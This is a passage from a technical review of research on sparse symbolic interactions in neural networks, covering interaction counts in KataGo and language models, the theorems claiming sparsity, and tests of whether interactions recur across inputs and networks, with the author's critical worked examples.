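| Five-layer, skip connections | TV news | 10 | 1,024 | 80 | 7.8% |
| ResNet-32 | Handwritten digits | 8 | 256 | 7 | 2.7% |
| Convolutional network | Sentiment of film reviews | 8 | 256 | 40 | 15.6% |
| Convolutional network | Grammatical acceptability | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.0% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | Grammatical acceptability | 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |

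The counts seem to depend more on the task than on the network. Two different networks trained on the census data both have 16 salient terms, while the same two designs trained on TV news have 60 and 80. The share of possible terms that are salient varies even more, partly because the number of possible terms doubles with each variable. Sixteen out of 4,096 is very sparse, but 40 out of 256 is nearly one in six, which is sparse only in a loose sense.

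Later that year Li and Zhang extended the count to more image classifiers and to networks that recognize 3D objects. Their tasks included tic-tac-toe endgames, locating a phone from Wi-Fi signals and detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces. They counted both AND and OR terms, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input at a threshold of 5% of the largest effect. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, which give 512 subsets and about a thousand possible AND and OR terms, so 20 to 80 interactions would be about 2% to 8% of them. They used a stricter threshold of 10% for a later experiment in the same paper.

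### A network that plays Go

Most of these tasks are fairly easy for a modern network, but Go is harder because moving one or two stones can reverse the result of a game. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) counted interactions in KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players. They analyzed its value network, which estimates each side's chance of winning, and took the log-odds of a win for White as the output.

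The variables were ten stones, five of each color, in positions that KataGo had reached by playing against itself. Any other stones stayed on the board throughout. Masking is unusually natural here because removing a stone leaves an empty point, so the researchers did not have to invent a baseline value.

With the ordinary AND-OR fit, 80% to 85% of the interactions were negligible. Ten stones give 1,023 non-empty sets with two terms each, so 300 to 400 terms were salient. Most of these were of high order. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training games, in which the two sides always have similar numbers of stones. When masking leaves one side far ahead, additional stones hardly change the network's score.

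A score that levels off has high-order AND terms even if no particular group of stones matters. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each of the first two stones and then stays constant. Every group of three stones has an AND term of −1, every group of four has +2, every group of five has −3, and the full set of ten has +8.

To remove this effect, they subtracted from each output a correction that depended only on how many more white stones than black ones were left. The correction has eleven values, one for each possible difference from −5 to +5, and the optimizer adjusts them to make the interactions sparser. They also proposed an extra penalty on interactions among six or more stones. In 50 positions analyzed with the revised method, more than 90% of interactions were small, and about 100 to 250 interactions were usually enough to explain a position.

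KataGo is the least sparse network in this literature. The threshold for salience was 15% of the largest effect, three times as high as Li and Zhang's, yet KataGo still had more salient interactions than any of their networks. The revised count also leaves out the general advantage of having more stones, which is in the correction rather than the interactions. Zhou and colleagues considered the remaining list too long to teach to human players, so they looked for smaller groups of stones that appeared in many interactions.

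### Larger models in 2026

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt for language models that include Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. The prompts came from a set of financial texts and from Wikipedia, and the variables were ten meaningful words picked at random. When the paper compares two models, the shared interactions and those found in only one model total 60 to 100 per prompt.

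Zhang and colleagues made the broadest count and stated their threshold for salience. They covered four image classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers), the PointNet object recognizer, Phi-4, five sizes of Qwen2.5, and several smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ten variables give 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, and PointNet's nine give 1,024. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, which would be 0.5% to 3.9% of the possible effects for a model with ten variables.

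These figures are averages for whole models, so individual inputs can have many more interactions. They are also lower than those in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, although Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B appear in both studies. Zhang and colleagues chose their words and phrases by hand and explained the token that each model predicted, whereas the other study picked words at random and explained a token that two models both ranked highly. A model's count therefore depends on these choices, even when n is fixed.

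*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* also gives a figure of 50 to 150. It covers vision transformers, ResNets with up to 152 layers and language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It calls this range an empirical observation in one place and says in another that earlier work had "proven" it. The first description is right, because the theorems in the next section give upper bounds under certain conditions and don't determine how many interactions a particular network will have.

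### Whether the largest terms are enough

To test whether a short list of terms is enough, Zhang and colleagues kept the 100 largest effects for each input and discarded the rest. They then calculated the output that these 100 terms predict for every masked sample, and compared it with the network's real output using

R² = 1 − Σ(v − ĥ)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where ĥ is the prediction and v̄ is the average of v over all masked versions of the same input. Both sums run over all masked samples of all inputs. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. The prediction includes their fitted constant, which equals the average gap on each input between the network's output and the sum of the terms.

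R² was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, so the squared error is 0.3% of the variance and the typical error is about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs. The algebra doesn't guarantee this match, so it is evidence about the networks.

But the test used 100 terms, and the average number of salient terms was between 10 and 79. For the sparsest model, about 90 of the 100 terms were below the threshold on a typical input. The result therefore supports the claim that 100 terms are enough, but doesn't show whether the salient terms alone would be. Pooling the inputs also gives more weight to those whose outputs vary a lot, so a poor match on an input with a small range of outputs would barely affect the total.

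### Sparsity and model size

Zhang and colleagues report that sparsity stayed "relatively stable" across model sizes. The largest Qwen2.5 model they tested has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. A larger network might have more interactions because it can learn more patterns. They also consider that a smaller network might have more, because it represents the task badly and learns redundant or noisy interactions.

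They take the result as a sign that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what networks learn. I don't think the comparison is strong enough evidence for that. Every language model in it predicted one token from ten variables, using the same collection of 100 sentences. If the low counts came mostly from the small number of variables, or from outputs that change gradually as words are revealed, they would be just as stable across model sizes. The comparison does show that sparsity isn't limited to small networks or to large ones. The average counts differ almost eightfold between the models, so something other than size must also matter.

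### How the thresholds and variables affect the count

When the threshold is a share of the largest effect, one dominant interaction can push many others below it. Suppose an input has one effect of 10, ten effects of 1 and a hundred effects of 0.4. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is 0.5 and 11 interactions count as salient. If the largest effect were 5, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the count would rise to 111, even though the other 110 effects are unchanged.

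The 2026 threshold avoids this problem, but few interactions will tend to pass it on inputs whose output changes little between fully masked and fully visible. The threshold is 2% of the average change across inputs, so it is the same for every input to a given network. If the average change is 10, the threshold is 0.2. On an input whose output changes by only 1, an interaction then has to account for a fifth of that change to count.

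The choice of variables matters at least as much. For the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used the ten most active blocks out of 25. There are 300 pairs among 25 blocks and 45 among ten, so 85% of the possible pairs were never candidates. Choosing active blocks may well raise the count among those ten, because a patch of empty sky would probably interact with nothing. Even so, the whole photograph could have far more salient interactions than the 79 found among ten blocks.

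### Comparison with a model of pairs

Fifty salient interactions are a small share of 2,048, but a more demanding comparison is with the size of a model that has no high-order terms. With ten variables, such a model has 56 coefficients: a constant, ten single-variable terms and 45 pairs. The networks need about as many salient interactions, and sometimes more. In the 2023 table, the sentiment classifier has 40 salient terms over eight variables, while a complete model of singles and pairs has only 37 coefficients.

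How well such a model fits depends on what the network does, and a made-up function shows how good the fit can be. Suppose the output starts at 0 and each visible variable closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so that v = 1 − 0.8^k when k of the ten variables are visible. No combination of variables is special, and each additional variable adds less than the one before, as might happen when several words in a review express the same opinion.

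The AND terms of this function are 0.2 for each variable, −0.04 for each pair, 0.008 for each trio, and so on with alternating signs. None of the 1,023 terms is exactly zero. The 5% rule sets the threshold at 0.01, and the 2% rule, applied to this input alone, sets it at 0.018. Under both rules, 55 terms are salient, namely the ten single variables and the 45 pairs. A function with no learned patterns would therefore have a count well within the published ranges.

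An ordinary least-squares fit with the 56 coefficients also reproduces this function on all 1,024 masked samples with an R² of 0.998. So a figure like 0.997 is not enough evidence by itself that a network relies on particular combinations of words or patches. The 2026 test was harder, though, because Zhang and colleagues did not refit their terms after discarding the others. If we keep the 55 salient AND terms of the made-up function at their original weights and add only a constant, R² drops to 0.39, because the many small terms have a large combined effect once most variables are visible.

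Using OR terms lowers the count further. The same function is also a sum of OR gates with positive weights, and only ten of these exceed the 2% threshold. But those ten supply just 30% of the output on the complete input, so they would be a poor explanation even though a count of ten would look very sparse.

In a real combination, by contrast, the output might be 1 only when five particular variables are all visible. One AND term is then enough, while the best model of singles and pairs reaches an R² of only 0.48. Fitting that model's 56 coefficients to a network's outputs and comparing the result with the 100-term explanation would help to separate learned combinations from evidence that accumulates. The fit needs no new runs of the network. No published comparison of this kind was found for the networks in these studies.

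### What an untrained network would show

Untrained networks would be a better control than random numbers, but a search found no counts for them or for random smooth functions put through the same procedure.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports that before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders, and that early training removes much of it. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) likewise describes noise interactions that come from the random starting weights and gradually disappear during normal training. These results show that training changes the interactions, but they don't show how many were salient at the start.

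*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) models an untrained network mathematically, treating every interaction as random noise drawn from the same bell curve. In this model, total interaction strength peaks at medium orders only because there are more sets of medium size. For example, ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

The same assumption also implies how many interactions would be salient. Among 1,023 values drawn from one bell curve, the largest is usually about 3.4 times the standard deviation, so the 5% rule would set the threshold at about 0.17 standard deviations. Nearly nine out of ten interactions would exceed it. A trained network with 80 salient terms would be extremely sparse by comparison. But the nine-in-ten figure comes from the assumption, not from measuring a network. A real untrained network computes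 a continuous function of its input, and hiding one word out of ten may change its output only a little, so its interactions could be much sparser than independent noise.

How a network is trained can affect its sparsity, even when the architecture and data stay the same. Ren and colleagues trained each of three types of network twice on the TV news data, once normally and once adversarially (on inputs altered to fool the network). In the adversarially trained versions, fewer AND terms explained the same share of the output.

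Li and Zhang also trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise, which could have been a useful control. They measured whether the same interactions recurred across inputs and pushed towards the same category, but not whether these networks had more interactions.

Another of their experiments shows that a simpler set of interactions isn't necessarily a sign of good learning, because it can mean that the network has found a shortcut. They recolored bird photographs so that the birds were blue and the backgrounds red, which let a classifier succeed using color alone. In networks trained on these pictures, interactions between patches accounted for a smaller share of the total effect than in networks trained on the originals.

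### The largest models tested

The largest language models in these counts have about 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and there appears to be no count for a frontier model. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* lists this as a limitation and attributes it to the computation required. The counts' stability from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters is some reason to expect similar counts in somewhat larger models, but this is an extrapolation.

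An exhaustive count for 100 sentences with ten variables each takes 102,400 model runs, which is feasible for many larger models with published weights. Closed models are harder for outsiders to test because this method replaces a word's internal vector with a baseline vector, which a normal text interface doesn't allow. Outsiders would have to delete words or substitute other text, so they would compute interactions for a different set of masked samples.

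Every language-model count also covers only a single next token. The models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 can write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and we can't infer from a sparse explanation of one token in such a chain how many interactions it would take to explain the whole answer.

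## Mathematical conditions under which interactions are sparse

Counting interactions shows that particular networks have few salient ones, but it doesn't explain why or predict how many another network will have. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) try to prove that sparsity follows from a few ordinary properties of a network's outputs. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and Zhang's group released a revised argument in August 2026. Both versions start from how much the output rises, on average, as more of the input becomes visible, and use no facts about the network's architecture or weights. Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task, particularly from tasks that require a network to handle partly hidden inputs smoothly.

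The paper passed peer review, but ICLR's official record doesn't include the reviewers' reports, and a search didn't find them.

### The three conditions

The proof uses ū(m), the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masked samples that keep exactly m of the n variables. With ten variables, ū(3) is the average of 120 such differences. ū(0) is always zero, and ū(n) is the change in v from the fully masked input to the complete one.

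The first condition is an *order limit*, which requires that I(S) = 0 for every set S of more than M variables, for some M smaller than n. Ren, Gao and colleagues defend it by pointing out that an AND among 100 variables would switch off if any one of them were missing. They regard such an elaborate pattern as a product of overfitting that networks rarely learn.

The next condition, *monotonicity*, requires that ū(m) never fall as m rises. This applies only to the averages, so an extra word can still lower the output on a particular masked sample.

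The last condition, *gradual loss*, limits how fast the average falls when variables disappear:

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m

The larger the constant p is, the more masking can reduce the average gain. If p = 1, half of the variables must produce at least half of the average gain. If p = 1.5, they must produce at least 35% of it, and if p = 10, at least 0.1%.

### Derivatives and interactions

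The abstract states the order limit as the condition that the network has no non-zero derivatives above order M. The Taylor expansion connects derivatives to the order limit. Around a point b, it writes a smooth function as a weighted sum of products of powers of (x_i − b_i), where each weight depends on a derivative at b.

Suppose b holds the baseline values. Masking variable i then sets x_i − b_i to zero, which removes every Taylor term that contains i. Each term therefore behaves like an AND gate over the variables that appear in it. Since the AND decomposition is unique, I(S) must be the sum of all Taylor terms that contain every variable in S and no others. Take

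v = 3x_1 + x_1x_2 + 2x_1²x_2

with baselines of 0 and an input where both variables are 1. The first term gives I({1}) = 3. The other two both vanish if either variable is masked, so together they give I({1,2}) = 3.

A product of M + 1 different variables has degree at least M + 1, so if all derivatives above order M are zero, there are no interactions above order M. The reverse doesn't hold, since x_1⁵ has a nonzero fifth-order derivative but its only interaction is of order one.

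The derivative condition is very strict, because polynomials are the only smooth functions that satisfy it everywhere. It can also miss interactions in ReLU networks, which combine units of the form max(0, z). For example, the function max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) is flat around the point (0, 0), so every derivative there is zero, yet it is an AND gate on inputs of 0 and 1, with a pair interaction of 1. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks have no high-order derivatives in the strict sense, and suggest using finite differences instead. They also note that the rest of the proof needs only the order limit, so the derivatives can be left out.

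### From averages to a limit on the count

Let A(k) be the sum of all interactions of order k. The proof connects these sums to the averages ū(m). By universal matching, the gain on a masked sample is the sum of the non-empty interactions inside it. A random set of m variables contains a given set of k variables with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Averaging over all sets of size m therefore gives

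ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k)

The paper's appendix has an example function that can serve as a check:

v = x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_2 + x_3

There are five variables, all equal to 1, and the last two do nothing. The order sums are A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1, so the formula gives ū(2) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and ū(3) = 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9. (The appendix has 1.8, because it lists the output for variables 3, 4 and 5 as 0 when it should be 1.)

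The other two conditions restrict the left-hand side of the formula. Monotonicity keeps ū(m) from going below zero. Setting m′ = 1 in the gradual-loss condition gives an upper limit, so that

0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1)

An example with M = 2, 100 variables and p = 1.5 shows how this restricts the interactions. The formula for m = 1 gives A(1) = 100ū(1). For m = 100 it gives ū(100) = A(1) + A(2), which must lie between 0 and 1,000ū(1), so A(2) lies between −100ū(1) and 900ū(1). There are 4,950 pairs. If all their effects have the same sign and the threshold for salience is ū(1), at most 900 pairs can be salient. If the threshold is a tenth of ū(1), the limit rises to 9,000, which exceeds the number of pairs and so doesn't restrict how many can be salient.

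For general M, the result is

A(k) = (λ_k · n^{p+δ} + lower powers of n) · ū(1), with |λ_k| ≤ 1

To obtain it, Ren, Gao and colleagues write A(k)/ū(1) as a number in base n and merge its leading digits into one term. The extra exponent δ makes that term large enough for the biggest of the sums. They then limit δ by substituting the expression back into the inequality for ū(m), at a value of m where a weighted sum of the λ_k is not zero, and they prove that such an m exists. The weighted sum can be very close to zero, which makes the limit on δ very high, and it also depends on the A(k) themselves. The theorem therefore doesn't give a numerical limit that could be calculated in advance from n, M and p.

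The remaining step goes from the sum of the effects to their number. Positive and negative effects of the same order can offset each other, so a small A(k) might conceal many strong interactions. The *cancellation ratio* measures this:

η_k = Σ_{|S|=k} I(S) / Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|

It is 1 or −1 if all effects of order k have the same sign, and 0 if they offset each other completely. The absolute effects of order k therefore add up to |A(k)|/|η_k|. Each salient interaction contributes at least the threshold τ to that total, so their number R_k satisfies

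R_k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η_k|)

According to the project page, the number of salient interactions is much smaller than 2^n, provided that the effects do not fully cancel. When the maximum order M is small, the order limit already guarantees this. With 100 variables and M = 3, only 166,750 interactions are possible, compared with more than 10^30 subsets. A useful theorem would have to show that few of the interactions up to order M are salient, and the cancellation ratio matters a great deal for that.

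### The checks on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They took the first 1,000 suitable passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had each model predict the next meaningful word. The input variables were ten meaningful words from each passage. They counted only AND terms, with a threshold of 5% of the largest effect.

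| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with monotone averages | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Salient terms, monotone sentences | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient terms, other sentences | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Salient terms up to order nine | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Upper bound on that number | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

The measured values of p were around 0.9 to 1.5, so masking half of the words in these sentences left at least a third of the average gain.

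Between 10% and 15% of sentences were not monotone, which Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fully training a language model on such varied text. These sentences had more salient interactions than the others, about twice as many in Aquila-7B, but still far fewer than 1,024. So sparsity doesn't require monotonicity, though the two may be related.

The choice of sentences also somewhat inflates the monotone share. The paper dropped any sentence on which the output rose by less than a set amount between fully masked and fully visible (1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B). This removed every sentence whose output fell overall, and such sentences can't have monotone averages.

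Comparing the real counts with the bounds doesn't test the theorem, because the counts could not have exceeded the bounds. The expression for A(k) is an equation, so dividing |A(k)| by |η_k| gives back the total absolute effect of order k. The bound is therefore this total divided by the threshold, summed over the orders. For OPT-1.3B, a bound of 198 at a threshold of 5% means that all the absolute effects add up to about 9.9 times the largest one. In any network, the effects that exceed the threshold can't add up to more than the total of all absolute effects, so their number can't exceed the bound. This applies to the 29 salient effects in OPT-1.3B and to the 54 in the five-layer network trained on TV news data, which had a bound of 229.

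The order limit is weak in these experiments as well. Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9 with ten words as variables, so the limit excludes only the interaction among all ten words. A function that outputs 1 if at least one of nine particular words is present, and ignores the tenth, satisfies this limit. Its averages are 0.9 for one visible word and 1 for two or more, so it is monotone and meets the gradual-loss condition for any p above 0.16. But it has 511 AND terms, about half the possible number, all of absolute size one. The terms of each order all have the same sign, so cancellation doesn't explain why the conditions fail to ensure sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues exclude large OR relationships because they say these violate the order limit, but an OR violates it only if it has more than M variables.

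Even the single excluded interaction, the one among all ten words, may not have been negligible. In the table, monotone OPT-1.3B sentences average 29.06 salient terms over all orders and 28.73 up to order nine. If both averages cover the same sentences, the ten-word interaction was salient in about a third of them. For the other two models, the two averages differ by 0.18 and 0.03.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also support the order limit with plots in which high-order effects are close to zero for all three models. But they extracted these effects after the noise-removal step. At their 4% setting, that step can shift an interaction of order nine by up to 20 times the total change in output. The plots therefore show only that the optimizer could make high-order effects small.

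They defend the threshold by arguing that it is unrealistic for the many outputs in an interaction to nearly cancel without cancelling exactly, so most interactions below the threshold should be truly zero. But near-cancellation happens whenever the output levels off smoothly, as with the function 1 − 0.8^k from the previous section, whose effects shrink with each order but never reach zero.

### Functions that break the conditions

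Ren, Gao and colleagues list several kinds of function that are not sparse. The clearest is parity, where the output depends only on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even. Let v(S) be 1 when |S| is odd and −1 when it is even. Then v(T) = −(−1)^{|T|}, and in the definition of I(S) the two alternating signs combine into one that no longer depends on T:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T) = −(−1)^{|S|} · 2^{|S|}

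Consider a function of ten variables that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present and −1 otherwise. Its interactions are 2 for single variables, −4 for pairs, 8 for trios and −1,024 for the full set, although the output stays between −1 and 1. All 1,023 interactions are nonzero, but the 5% rule would count only the 386 among six or more variables, because its threshold is relative to the largest interaction. The Fourier expansion of the same function has only one nonzero coefficient.

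Parity has no cancellation within any order, but its averages jump back and forth between −1 and 1, so it fails monotonicity. Ren, Gao and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network classified all 1,000 of its training strings correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. At p = 9.9, half of the variables would have to produce only about 0.1% of the average gain. The conditions correctly separate this task, which needs every digit, from the language tasks, where p is near 1.

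They also name periodic outputs, such as v(S) = sin(Σ x_i) with the sum over the visible variables. A periodic function is a problem only if a few variables can move it through much of its cycle. If every x_i equals θ, the size of an interaction of order k is at most |2 sin(θ/2)|^k. This bound grows with the order when θ is more than a sixth of a full cycle and shrinks when θ is less. With θ = 0.1, it falls by a factor of about ten with each order, so only the lowest orders matter.

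Random noise in the outputs also destroys sparsity, because the variance it adds to an interaction doubles with each order. Ren, Gao and colleagues say that noisy outputs violate the order limit.

### A dense function that meets them

All three conditions concern averages or the highest orders, so they can hold even when outputs for sets of the same size differ greatly. A made-up function of four variables illustrates this. Its output is 0 when all four are masked, and the table gives its other outputs.

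| Variables kept | Output v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {3,4} | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| {1,2,4}, {2,3,4} | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 0 |

For {1,2,3}, the interaction is 0.75 − (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) + 0.75 = −0.1. The average outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They increase linearly, so they are monotone and satisfy the gradual-loss condition with p = 1. The interaction among all four variables is zero, so the order limit holds with M = 3. Yet 14 of the 15 non-empty interactions exceed 5% of the largest effect in magnitude.

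This function is consistent with the theorem, which allows for cancellation. The six pair effects sum to zero, as do the four trio effects, so η_2 and η_3 are both zero and the bound on R_k would require dividing by zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues treat cancellation separately, because their main argument assumes that |η_k| is much larger than 1/n. They accept that the bound is much higher when positive and negative effects almost cancel, but argue that it is still far below the number of possible interactions of order k if |η_k| is not "exponentially small".

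That proviso is hard to meet if the effects have random signs, because |η_k| is then typically about one divided by the square root of the number of interactions of order k. This is 0.06 for the 252 sets of five variables out of ten, and 0.002 for the 184,756 sets of ten out of twenty. At the middle order, the ratio shrinks exponentially, roughly halving with every two variables added. So the conditions rule out a dense network with random signs only if someone has checked that its effects don't cancel in this way.

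The four-variable example also generalizes. Whenever the averages lie on a straight line, the interaction among all n variables is zero, so the order limit holds with M = n − 1. Suppose a function of ten variables outputs |S|/10 plus a random deviation of typically 0.1, and the deviations for each size of set average exactly zero. This function satisfies all three conditions with p = 1 and M = 9, the same M as in the experiments. By a rough estimate, two-thirds of its 1,023 interactions would pass the 5% rule. The 4% adjustment used for removing noise would not make the function sparse, because most of the deviations are bigger than that.

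A real network is unlikely to behave like this, since hiding one more word seldom changes its output at random. But the argument was meant to explain why real networks don't behave this way, and the three conditions alone are not enough to explain it.

### The 2026 version

In the revised argument, Zhang and colleagues drop the order limit and the gradual-loss condition. They keep monotonicity and add *smoothness*, which concerns how the average output changes from one step to the next. With the outputs scaled so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) is below 1, they require

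|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ c/n

where v̄(k) is the average k-order output and c is a constant. The average rises by less than 1 over n steps, so a typical step is at most 1/n. With c = 1, one step may exceed the previous one by as much as 1/n. Zhang and colleagues say that both criteria hold for most inputs in the models they tested. They argue that averaging over so many masked samples smooths out irregularities in individual outputs.

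This removes the difficulty with M = 9, because the new criteria don't mention the order of interactions at all. The new bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(η · ε)

where ε is both the permitted matching error and the threshold for salience. M no longer stands for the highest order. It is now the solution of a minimization problem: find order sums for AND and OR terms that reproduce every average v̄(k) to within ε, and make the total of their absolute values as small as possible. The cancellation ratio η is different too. Instead of a separate ratio for each order, there is now one for all orders together, equal to the total of the absolute order sums divided by the total of the absolute effects.

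To see how large M can be, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences of averages for each choice of n, c and ε, all satisfying the two criteria. They solved the minimization for each sequence and used the 95th percentile of M, so one in twenty sequences has a larger M. They also measured η on real networks. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, and was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs to the language models and over 86.9% of inputs to the image networks.

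If the averages rise in a straight line from 0 to nearly 1, M is about 1. With ε = 0.02, the bound would be 133 salient effects at the average η for language models and 202 at the average η for image networks, out of 2,048 possible effects with ten variables. At η = 0.1, it would be 500. The bound rises steeply as η falls, so its average over many inputs is higher than the bound at the average η.

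M depends only on the averages, so it is the same for a sparse network and a dense one with the same averages. The four-variable function, for example, has the same averages as v(S) = |S|/4, which needs just four single-variable terms. Their bounds differ only through η, which for AND terms is 0.5 in the dense function and 1 in the simple one. The earlier version would have shown that the pairs and trios in the dense function cancel completely. Combining all the orders hides this, because the large single-variable effects keep the combined ratio at 0.5, which is higher than the average that Zhang and colleagues measured on real networks.

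For the ten-variable function with random deviations, η is about 0.002, again counting only AND terms. This would make the bound about 25,000, more than ten times the total number of effects. The measured ratios of 0.25 to 0.38 are good evidence that real networks are not like this function, but monotonicity and smoothness do not rule it out, since it satisfies both.

The extraction procedure also tends to raise η, because it minimizes the ratio's denominator, the sum of the absolute effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the distribution of η theoretically, so the size of η is an empirical finding about networks after this optimization.

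There is also a mismatch between the two minimizations. M is the smallest total of the *order sums*, while the extraction procedure looks for the smallest total of the *individual effects*. Consider

v = 1.5x_1 + 0.5(x_2 or x_3) − 0.5x_2x_3

The average outputs are 0.83, 1.33 and 1.5, which are monotone. The individual effects in this explanation have an absolute total of 2.5, the smallest possible for an exact explanation, and its order sums also total 2.5. But order sums with a total of only 1.5 can reproduce the same averages, using single-variable terms that sum to 0.5 and OR terms over pairs that sum to 1. If the extraction returns the explanation above, it can have at most 2.5/ε salient terms, while the formula for U gives a limit of 1.5/ε. The formula is guaranteed to hold only for an explanation whose order sums reach the minimum M.

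Measuring η requires the total absolute effect of all interactions, which the published studies obtain by computing every interaction. Once these are computed, researchers can count the salient ones directly. To predict sparsity, a theory would need to derive a lower bound on η from some property of networks or their training, and neither version of the proof does this.

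## Whether the same interactions recur across inputs, models and prompts

A short list of interactions can reproduce a network's outputs on one input without recurring on others. Li and Zhang argue that if I(S) only rewrites the output, a set of parts with a strong effect in one picture will probably have little effect in the next, because only a few of the hundreds of possible sets are strong in any picture. But if the network has learned that a front wheel and a light together suggest a motorbike, that set should be strong in many pictures of motorbikes. Li and Zhang devised measurements for this and their other requirements for real concepts.

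### Different inputs from one category

To compare inputs, they extract the salient interactions from every input in a category and count how often each one appears. The k most frequent make up a "dictionary", D_k. Its score is the average share of an input's salient interactions that the dictionary contains:

ρ(k) = average over inputs x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

where Ω_x is the set of salient interactions on input x. If a motorbike has 40 salient interactions and 30 of them are in the dictionary, its coverage is 75%.

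In 2023, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions when the threshold for salience was 10% of the largest effect. With a looser threshold of 5%, similar coverage took 40 to 150 interactions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their own threshold and dictionaries of 100 interactions, which covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and 68.7% on 100 of motorbikes.

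These tests need variables that mean the same thing in every input, so people labeled nine parts of each face, such as the left eye, the nose and the hair, and nine parts of each motorbike. Without the labels, the same two variables might be an eye and the mouth in one photograph but a cheek and the chin in another. The networks respond in similar ways to the same labeled parts, but people had already matched those parts across pictures.

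Li and Zhang also tested face photographs without labeled parts, using software that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. The interactions were still sparse, and some covered recognizable combinations such as both eyes. They report that these interactions also recur across photographs, but support this with example pictures rather than a dictionary score.

Neither dictionary test covers language models, where the same phrase can appear anywhere in a sentence. But in one of Li and Zhang's examples, "It is not too fast and not too slow", a sentiment classifier had an interaction of +6.49 for the first "not too" and +4.87 for the second.

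Some coverage would occur by chance, because the dictionary consists of the interactions that were most frequent in the same inputs being scored. Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR terms. If 50 faces each had 40 salient terms picked at random, the 100 most frequent terms would account for about 23% of all the salient terms. The published figures are far higher, so random selection of this kind does not explain the recurrence.

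However, a dictionary could also score well by containing all the small sets. Nine single parts and 36 pairs, with an AND and an OR term for each, make 90 entries. Anyone could write that list without running a network, and it would cover most salient interactions if most of them are of low order. Comparing this list with the 100-term dictionaries would show how much of the coverage comes from particular combinations of parts.

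### Different networks trained for one task

To compare two networks, Li and Zhang gave both the same input and measured what share of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. They tried pairs with the same architecture but different starting weights, and pairs with different architectures. They kept the threshold for salience in the second network at 5% of its largest effect and raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30%. As they raised it, the shared fraction rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. For random sets of the same size, the fraction was usually below 0.05.

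The higher figures come from an easier test than the lower ones. At 30%, the first network's few strongest interactions need only a modest effect in the second to count as shared. An interaction could be the strongest in the first network, have only 6% of the largest effect in the second, and still count as shared.

Ren and colleagues used a stricter measure in their CVPR paper. For two networks with interactions w(S) and w′(S) on the same input, the similarity is

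J = Σ_S min(|w(S)|, |w′(S)|) / Σ_S max(|w(S)|, |w′(S)|)

The agreement score is 1 when every interaction has the same size in both networks. If an interaction is 2 in one network and 1 in the other, half of it counts as agreement. The paired networks had the same architecture and differed only in their starting weights. Ren and colleagues also compared networks after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network.

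| Network | Training | TV news | Census | Bike sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | Normal | 0.60 | 0.49 | not given |
| Two-layer | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.63 | not given |
| Five-layer | Normal | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Five-layer | Adversarial | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Five-layer, skip connections | Normal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five-layer, skip connections | Adversarial | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

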